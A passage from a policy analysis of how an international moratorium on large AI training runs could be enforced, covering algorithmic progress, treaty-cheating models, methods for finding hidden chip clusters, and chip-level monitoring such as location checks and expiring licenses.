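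A gain of less than 100 times over eleven years would put *a* at about 1.5 or less for small projects. That would do little to help a ban, because the runs that Gundlach and colleagues call small used only about 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can supply in seconds. One H100 can supply more than the 10²² FLOP that they treat as large in a year, so someone willing to run a single chip for that long would get most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale.

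The extrapolation is also uncertain because the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP and left out better training data and everything invented after 2023. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a comparison closer to the relevant scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, roughly what sixteen H100s could supply in seven months. It scores far better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, and the difference implies that a was between 2 and 5. OpenAI may have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model, in which case some of that gain depended on the larger model.

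*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives another reason to expect better techniques to help small developers. It attributes the most capable models mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute, and finds that techniques matter most below the frontier, where they let smaller and cheaper models match existing capabilities. But some companies need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, partly because some of the best techniques are trade secrets. An illicit group without those secrets could be years behind the published trend.

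### Whether a ban would slow research by itself

If researchers need large experiments to discover better methods, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that an important idea may look unimpressive in a small test, so people without big computers might not recognize it.

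Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that progress depends on the compute available for experiments and that ideas get harder to find. In the long run, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If that growth rate halves, *a* falls to its square root, for example from 3 to about 1.7. If experimental compute stops growing, their equation implies that methods keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

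The model leaves out that researchers, or AI systems doing research, might make up for scarce compute by thinking harder. It may also fit improvements in training data poorly, since some need more labor than computation. The draft agreement would still allow anyone to run experiments of up to 10²² FLOP. A limit on compute would probably reduce a, but nobody has shown that a would fall to nearly 1, which is why the drafters want to restrict research too.

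### A worked timetable

C₀ is unknown, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times the draft agreement's ceiling. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed supply about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and one supplies about 3 × 10²². The training requirement would have to fall about 200-fold for sixteen chips to train the system in a year, and about 3,300-fold for one chip to do so.

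| Hardware, running for one year | FLOP supplied | Years until enough, a = 6 | a = 3 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 3 | 9 | 37 |
| 16 H100s | 5 × 10²³ | 3 | 5 | 13 | 56 |
| 1 H100 | 3 × 10²² | 4.5 | 7 | 20 | 85 |
| Home computer with a third of an H100's power | 10²² | 5 | 8 | 23 | 97 |

The columns for 6 and 3 roughly describe a world where research continues freely. The columns for 1.5 and 1.1 describe bans that fail to stop all research, with much more continuing at 1.5 than at 1.1.

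Leakage can be measured as the share of the usual yearly progress, on a logarithmic scale, that continues despite the ban. If half of it continues, every projected date is twice as far away, and if a tenth continues, ten times as far. To keep sixteen chips too weak for a dangerous training run for thirty years, a research ban would have to hold the yearly factor *a* below about 1.2. That means stopping 84 percent of progress if *a* would otherwise be 3, and 90 percent if 6.

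If *a* stays at 3, governments could rely mainly on facility monitoring for the first three years, because a dangerous run would need more chips than a small group could easily buy and house. After that, a hidden cluster of a hundred chips would be enough for a dangerous run, and governments would have to rely on supplier monitoring to find it. After five years, the sixteen-chip clusters that the draft agreement exempts would be dangerous, and governments would have to lower the limit. After seven or eight years, they would have to monitor individual devices, including home computers, or take away those capable of a dangerous run.

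If *a* fell to 1.1, a hundred chips could still be too few for a dangerous training run when a thirty-year ban ended. Whether the ban ever needed device monitoring would therefore depend largely on how well governments could stop people from improving algorithms, and stopping them would require some checks on researchers.

These dates also depend heavily on other assumptions. If a dangerous system needs ten times as much compute, every date comes about two years later when a is 3, and 24 years later when a is 1.1. Running the chips for longer makes more difference when progress is slow. With a at 1.1, someone willing to run sixteen chips for ten years could start after about 31 years and finish after 41, instead of waiting 56 years to begin a one-year run.

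Better hardware could undo much of the benefit of a strict research ban. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, yields a gain of about 32 times in ten years. If consumer chips kept improving that fast, then with a at 1.1, one chip would be enough for a dangerous training run after about 18 years rather than 85. A limit on H100-equivalents would still formally apply to such chips, but a single graphics card could eventually exceed it. Governments would therefore have to limit the performance of consumer chips as well.

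On the other hand, the dates for a single chip may be too early, because the calculation counts only arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, far less than training a large model takes, so the run would have to move data in and out of slower storage and would take longer.

### How training thresholds lose their force

Barnett argues that a limit on training compute works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that people can train below the limit is harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. He thinks governments would probably have to give up on controlling AI through compute if one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

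Distributed training has a similar effect without reducing total compute. It links many small clusters over the internet, each perhaps small enough to be legal. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Barnett concedes that skilled operators might evade the providers, which would leave detection to intelligence agencies.

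A new kind of AI might also need much less training. Developers can already create a milder version of this problem by letting an existing model compute for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such "reasoning" models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it made the models more expensive to run. A limit on training doesn't cover the extra computation used to run them. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required a great deal of this computation, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

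Finally, restrictions on research could fail if researchers move to countries that refuse to cooperate or if governments run secret programs. Restrictions on human researchers would also be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Unlike a broken monitoring system, which inspectors can repair, a published method can't be made secret again. He recommends acting early because there may be no clear warning before control becomes impossible. This advice is weak because it would apply equally well at almost any time and to almost any restriction. It supports cheap steps that keep options open, such as recording who buys AI chips, more strongly than it supports an immediate halt.

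### Once a dangerous model exists

The timetable assumes that nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. If somebody had, governments would also have to monitor inference. Barnett considers this much harder, because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. They would also have to find and monitor every cluster large enough to run the dangerous model.

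Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its owner could not prove that no copies remained. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive disk. During training, developers routinely make many copies, spread across many chips, and save earlier versions, so an insider could keep one. Barnett therefore thinks that creating a dangerous model should be enough to trigger monitoring of its developer's inference, even if the developer never releases it.

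Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes models that could greatly speed up the development of a more dangerous one, and models that someone could modify to do so. Under that definition, governments might have to monitor inference before any model could cause a catastrophe directly. A model that automated AI research could also raise the risk without any forbidden training run, by generating better methods for people to use.

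If the weights became public, home users might soon be able to run a comparable model. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models as capable as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 percent on a test of advanced science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on such tests.

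That was still Epoch AI's latest figure for home hardware in late November 2026, according to the list in its *Open-weight models*. Its newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, and in October it estimated that they trailed by six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. Many open-weight models are too large for a home computer, but a small company could run them.

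These figures are for running models and don't measure how soon someone could train one at home. They also describe a world in which companies are free to build powerful models and publish the weights, much of which a moratorium would stop. But if a dangerous model leaked, governments might have only months before people could run an equally capable one on hardware that millions of households own.

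### Shorter warning and the cost of deterrence

Even between governments, a long pause can become harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months, with one starting six months behind the other. Both countries keep acquiring chips, and their compute doubles every six months. If the country that is behind cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it cheats after one year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The later it cheats, the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

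Monitoring in the model finds a secret program at an average rate of m times a month. If the leader has w months to respond:

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

After a discovery, the leader restarts development, and the follower loses most of what it hoped to gain. In Gan's example, each country values continued cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. This requires monitoring, m, to be at least 0.383 / w, where w is the warning time, so halving the warning time doubles the monitoring needed.

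Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's chosen costs, that limits the level of monitoring, m, to about 0.056, which is enough only while a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up, giving the leader that long to respond. After 18.9 months the follower could catch up faster than that, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months. By then, too little of the planned pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up before it ends, so the model no longer applies. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

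Gan presents the inputs as illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end after 10.9 months instead of 18.9. If the treaty stopped both countries from adding chips, compute growth would not shorten warning time, but leaked algorithmic progress could shorten it in much the same way. The standard of deterrence is also low for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

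The model has little direct bearing on small groups. Its two players each gain from the pause, help pay for the inspections and fear that the other will restart the race. A small group has signed nothing, and a government can't deter it by threatening to build dangerous AI itself. Governments would have to rely on finding and punishing offenders, and some offenders would ignore the threat of punishment.

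The link between time and monitoring does carry over. To catch 90 percent of illegal runs before they finish, m has to be about 2.3 divided by the length of a run in months. Inspectors would need to uncover a year-long run after about five months on average, and a one-month run after about 13 days. If a is 3, a run that now occupies sixteen chips for a year would take four months on the same chips after one year of progress, and about six weeks after two. Inspectors would then have to uncover runs nine times as fast to catch the same share.

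## Engineering studies of finding hidden chips

How quickly inspectors could uncover an illegal training run depends mainly on how many chips it uses. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs its own power lines, while sixteen chips fit in one cabinet. In an appendix to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues list eleven ways to find chips and rate each one for six sizes of cluster, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to one. The researchers based these ratings on their judgment and did not test the methods or measure how often each one succeeds.

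The table below gives their ratings of methods a government could use to search its own territory. "Strong" means they consider a method very useful, and "partial" means they consider it somewhat useful but unreliable.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | – |
| Sales records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | – |
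| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | – |
| Interviews and informants | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | – |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Strong | Partial | – | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Partial | Partial | – | – | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | – |
| Buying or storing owners' chips | – | – | Partial | Strong | Strong | – |
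| Black-market monitoring | – | – | Partial | Strong | Strong | – |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | Strong | Strong | – |
| Location tracking by chip software | – | – | – | Partial | Partial | – |
| **Time to register all such clusters** | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 | Never |

A second set of ratings covers foreign governments that want to check whether a country has declared everything. For them, whistleblowers are a strong method at every size down to sixteen chips, because an insider can tell them things they could not otherwise learn. Electricity data become a strong method for the two largest sizes, partly because governments share such data more readily than other intelligence. This set leaves out stings, since few countries would let foreign police run them.

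The dates in the bottom row closely follow the time each cluster would need to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.2 days for 10,000 chips, 12 days for 1,000, 117 days for 100 and two years for sixteen. The dates therefore look more like targets than forecasts of how fast the police could work. The largest clusters could reach the ceiling before even the first target date, since 100,000 chips would need less than three hours. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want governments to locate the big data centers before the agreement takes effect and send staff there on the first day.

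The early targets would cover most of the world's AI chips, which sit in a few very large facilities. But most clusters are small, and authorities would spend the next two years looking for them.

### Heat and electricity

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so large data centers need cooling equipment as well as substations and power lines. Satellites can photograph all of these. Infrared cameras may also help, because a data center that runs constantly stays within a narrow range of temperatures all day.

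These signs fade as clusters shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, traced how the cooling equipment changes with size.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
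| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A data center with 10,000 chips stands out because it needs heavy cooling but only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Among US commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. But a cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no unusual equipment on the outside.

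Koopmanschap and Barten found one test of this reasoning. Joshua Clymer built software that picks out data centers in satellite images. It recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. That is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public does. On the other hand, the estimate that satellites can detect clusters down to about 10,000 chips assumes that nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if an owner were determined to conceal them.

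Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are also doubtful about satellites. They think a government could hide a site with 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt load would not be unusual.

Electricity companies' records, which police already search for cannabis farms and hidden crypto mines, could also help find hidden chips. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a training run draws nearly the same amount at every hour. But so do cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories, and an owner who generates power on site might not appear in the records.

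For a small cluster, the arithmetic is simple. One H100 draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to an average American home. The comparison is closer if it includes cooling and the rest of the server, which bring the total to about 1.2 kilowatts per chip on Scher and Thiergart's figures. For sixteen chips:

- chips alone: 16 × 0.7 kW = 11.2 kW
- with servers and cooling: 16 × 1.2 kW = about 19 kW

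A single chip uses less power than a portable heater. For a few hours each night, a house with sixteen chips can look much like one with an electric car, whose home charger commonly draws between 7 and 11 kilowatts. The chips run constantly, though, and would use about 460 kilowatt-hours a day, more than fifteen times as much as an average American home. An electricity company could notice that in a house, but it would have much less reason to notice it in a small restaurant or a convenience store, where ovens and refrigerators can use a similar amount.

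Even a good screening program would flag far more innocent businesses than illegal clusters, because the clusters would be so rare. Suppose 50 clusters of 100 chips each are hidden among a million businesses with similar electricity use. A program that flagged 90 percent of the clusters and 1 percent of the innocent businesses would flag 45 clusters and about 10,000 innocent businesses. Inspectors would have to visit more than 200 innocent owners for each guilty one, unless they had other evidence to narrow the list.

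The electrical signal will also weaken if chips keep getting more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, a cluster with the computing power of sixteen H100s would draw about 2 kilowatts with its cooling after five years, and less than 200 watts after ten, which a desktop computer can draw. A ban that lasted decades could not rely on electricity records to find small clusters unless it also stopped chip makers from improving efficiency.

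### Sales records and money

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centers because the buildings are hard to recognize. Fewer than twenty factories make AI chips, and inspectors could record each chip as it leaves. Searching for data centers would also waste much of the inspectors' time, since in 2024 more than 80 percent of data-center electricity went to work other than AI. Some of the data centers doing other work run secret government networks, and no country wants foreigners to visit those sites. Distributed training is another reason to track chips, because developers can get around a limit on the size of each site by using many small ones.

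Public information already reveals more about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to an owner, but had identified the buildings housing only about 15 percent of the chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and governments could demand records that it could not see. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

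This remainder puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a million chips could also form about 60,000 clusters of sixteen. Most of the chips' owners are probably ordinary companies that would declare them if the law required it, but some are not. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls.

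Those controls show how supplier monitoring works in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. The rest of the chips go through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. A seller is usually not legally responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knew the buyer meant to divert the chips.

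Avellar and Grunewald rate export document checks as low in effectiveness, because people can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. They rate stricter customer checks, in which sellers search company filings for links to banned buyers, as medium. These checks happen before a sale, so they don't show where the chips go later. The US agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave it short of resources. A moratorium would require much more, because authorities would have to track second-hand sales of one or two servers within every country, as well as large shipments abroad.

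Financial intelligence means searching payments for signs of forbidden activity. A large secret project would have to pay for chips, construction and skilled staff, and banks would hold some record of the payments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats financial audits only as a supplement to stronger methods, because a company can falsify its accounts. Financial intelligence also works less well for smaller purchases. One H100 costs about as much as a car, and many businesses could buy sixteen without spending enough to attract attention.

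Over a long ban, the most useful step might be to record every new chip from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments would then have to search only for chips sold before the ban. But any they missed could remain usable for much of the ban. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia data-center chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, 87 percent would still work after thirty years. The real share would probably be lower, since the study covered fairly new chips and old ones may fail faster.

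### Inspections

Most of these methods only identify places to search, which inspectors must then visit. A large data center is unmistakable from inside the building, where inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with official records. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such visits as high but would reserve them for the riskiest exports because of their cost. Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips that should be there, so they still depend on the sales records.

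Owners can deceive inspectors even during on-site inspections. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors saw non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers after the smugglers had shipped the real servers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials in advance and make sure the machines run.

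They also suggest a cheaper check that needs no visit. An official picks a serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Someone who had secretly sold a large share of the chips would soon be unable to produce a requested chip. This could work well for declared clusters, but an official can't ask for a chip that isn't on the register.

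In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on routine checks of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. It later began using a much wider range of information about each country. An AI treaty that inspected only declared data centers could similarly miss hidden ones.

One remedy is to let inspectors go almost anywhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, without a right of refusal. No member has ever used this power. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches under an AI treaty. This could protect people from arbitrary searches, but inspectors would still need some reason to suspect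 a particular building, and they might have none if the cluster is small.

### Stings, buybacks and whistleblowers

To find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, Scher and colleagues rely largely on methods that target people, such as having police pose as buyers or sellers of chips, infiltrate smuggling networks and watch repair shops. These methods can catch people who are still trading, but are much less likely to catch someone who bought two servers before the ban and told nobody. The "strong" rating for stings at 16 chips therefore seems generous.

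Governments could also pay owners to cooperate, either by buying their chips or by offering cheap electricity to owners who move them into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues propose that governments also buy broken chips, so that nobody can repair them and use them elsewhere. Buybacks involve little surveillance and should work well on people who don't want to break the law. The remaining owners would be a smaller group who valued their chips more than the money or had something to hide.

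Whistleblowers could reveal some of what that group was doing. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) argues that employees and contractors are likely to notice many AI risks before outsiders can, but warns that people who report their employers frequently face retaliation. European Union law already requires confidential reporting channels and protects people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. Scher would add large rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial crime. The commission pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to insiders in a secret government project and their whole families.

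Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting an illegal project, a project with 287 insiders has a 94 percent chance of exposure, one with ten has a 10 percent chance, and one with two has a 2 percent chance. The real chances could be lower, because the leaders of a secret project would choose people they trusted and hide its purpose from many of them. Baker and colleagues also expect projects to need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

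### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, group the available methods into six largely independent layers. They designed each layer so that, if fully developed, it could verify a whole agreement by itself, and the other layers could catch what it missed.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that chips keep of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
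| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors beside chips | Power use and other physical measurements | Measurements are imprecise, so small violations could go unnoticed |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees tell inspectors | Depends on how well people lie |
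| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The methods inside chips and on networks still need much research and testing, while whistleblower programs and interviews could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but nobody has yet tried the six layers together.

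Their optimism applies only to large projects, which they define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. They left out smaller projects partly because checking for them could require intrusive monitoring of less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware. They also doubt that the layers that rely on people would work reliably against small projects, which need few accomplices.

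Adding layers makes a system stronger only if they cover every way of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Perfect monitoring of declared data centers would therefore do little good if an undeclared cluster could do the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect that, as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

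### Where the methods give out

Monitoring begins to shift from facilities to suppliers somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 chips. Below that range, satellites and electricity records can no longer distinguish data centers from ordinary buildings, so authorities have to start with chip sellers' customers. Inspectors are still useful, but someone else has to give them a name and an address.

Supplier monitoring works less well for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. At those sizes, Scher and colleagues give sales records only a partial rating for domestic searches and rely more on stings, buybacks and informants. They expect registering every cluster above the 16-chip limit to take two years. In the illustrative timetable for threefold yearly progress, 16 chips become enough for a dangerous run after five years, so authorities would have about three years after completing the register before they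 had to start again with smaller clusters.

The studies offer very little help in finding clusters of fewer than sixteen chips. Scher calls a cluster of about eight H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters, though he has not studied the question in depth. None of the eleven methods receives even a partial rating for finding a single chip.

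Authorities could still find some small clusters, for example if an owner boasted, a business partner called the police, or a buyer turned out to be an undercover officer. Avellar and Grunewald argue that an imperfect check is worth having if it makes cheating more expensive. That argument is sound for export controls, which can succeed by slowing a rival down, but weaker for a ban on something that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone succeeds at it.

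Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably can't indefinitely prevent violations that need only a fixed amount of computing or produce a fixed level of capability. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, giving societies time to prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread. That would not satisfy supporters of a decades-long moratorium, who want to stop anyone from building dangerous systems at all. Once a few chips were enough to build such a system, enforcing the moratorium would require device monitoring.

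## Tests of monitoring inside chips and on networks

Engineers have proposed two ways to monitor chips without entering the building that houses them. The chip could report its location and activity, or monitoring could take place on the network that connects it to the outside world. Some of the chip technology is already on sale, but its makers built it to manage data centers and stop smuggling, not to enforce a limit on training.

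### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A location check would work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and records a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but can't forge it.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
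3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, to be sure that the right chip replied, and measures the delay.
5. Servers in other places do the same. Each delay puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

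greatest possible distance in kilometers = 100 × delay in milliseconds

A chip in Shanghai can't appear to be in Singapore, because its reply to a server there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

Ordinary network delays also make the circles larger. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius covers more than four times the area of Singapore. That accuracy is good enough for export controls, which mostly depend on what country a chip is in. Enforcers of a moratorium would need to know which building the chip was in, and also what it was computing, which its location doesn't reveal.

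Scher and Thiergart see the imprecision as an advantage, since owners might accept a check that reveals only a chip's general location. They think the main security problem is protecting the secret key. Anyone who extracted it could answer the check from a permitted place while the chip ran somewhere else.

### What Nvidia has built and Congress has proposed

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large numbers of its data-center chips. Nvidia said at the time that the chips had no hardware tracking or kill switches. A small program that the owner installs on each server sends Nvidia readings of power use, temperature, activity and errors. The software also estimates a chip's location from message delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

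On newer chips, the software can also check for tampering. The chip measures its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and signs the result, which Nvidia compares with the values it expects. The check runs daily or on demand. It can reveal that someone has altered the firmware, but not whether the chip is training a forbidden model.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It didn't say when the requirement would begin. The software then covered just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The signed check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100, and Fleet Intelligence doesn't support consumer graphics cards.

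The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a timed signal or periodic visits by auditors. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for periodic visits, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

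The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalls the private reaction of Nvidia's engineers as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

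In November, senators were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense bill on December 3. Congress had not yet passed that bill. Even if the Chip Security Act became law, it would apply only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. A moratorium would need the same rule for chips that never left the United States.

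### Licenses that run out

Location checks help only if somebody acts on the results, whereas a time-limited license would make the chip itself stop working. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND describe a version called "offline licensing" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). The regulator issues a signed file that allows one chip to do a certain amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts the work it does, and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. To renew the license, the owner has to satisfy the regulator that the chip is still in the right place and being used as permitted. The owner can load the file by hand, so the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection.

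Licensing could disable hidden chips that most searches would miss, because a chip would stop working once its license expired. The length of the license would limit how much computation the owner could do before then. Sixteen H100s with new three-month licenses could supply about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of the draft agreement's ceiling. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, that much computation could train about as capable a model in two years as 10²⁴ FLOP can today, so regulators would have to shorten the licenses.

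Whoever controlled the signing key could also switch off any licensed computer in the world. A thief or a hostile government might use that power against a hospital or a newspaper. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any monitoring tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. This requirement protects better against one dishonest official than against governments that agree with each other.

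### Tamper resistance, and chips already sold

Signed replies and licenses work only if the owner cannot alter the chip or read its key. One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The chip and processor would sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

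In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of such a system in less than two years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved problem. Nvidia's signed firmware check is a commercial version of one small part of such a system.

Existing security features give some idea of how difficult it will be to secure monitoring inside chips. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on features in Intel and AMD server processors that are meant to protect data even from a computer's owner. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret signing keys, which they could also use to defeat Nvidia's equivalent protection. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is a smaller problem for a company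 renting computers from a reputable data center than for a regulator, because an owner trying to break a training ban would already have that access.

Chips already in use are even harder to monitor. If a chip was made without a secret key and circuits to protect it, a software update can't add them. If a chip has suitable security hardware, new firmware could add a license check, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could choose not to install it. Governments could attach a separate processor or network monitor to an old chip, but they would first have to find the chip and get into the building. If they couldn't retrofit the chip, they would have to replace it. Remote monitoring is therefore least able to cover chips sold before a ban, many of which might keep working for decades.

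### The cryptocurrency limiter

Nvidia has tried once to restrict a single use of consumer graphics cards. In early 2021, gamers struggled to find cards because so many were going to Ethereum miners, who used them to earn cryptocurrency by running repetitive calculations. In February, Nvidia launched its RTX 3060 with software that was supposed to recognize Ethereum mining and slow it by about half. Games would run normally, and Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of processors. It did not restrict cards it had already sold.

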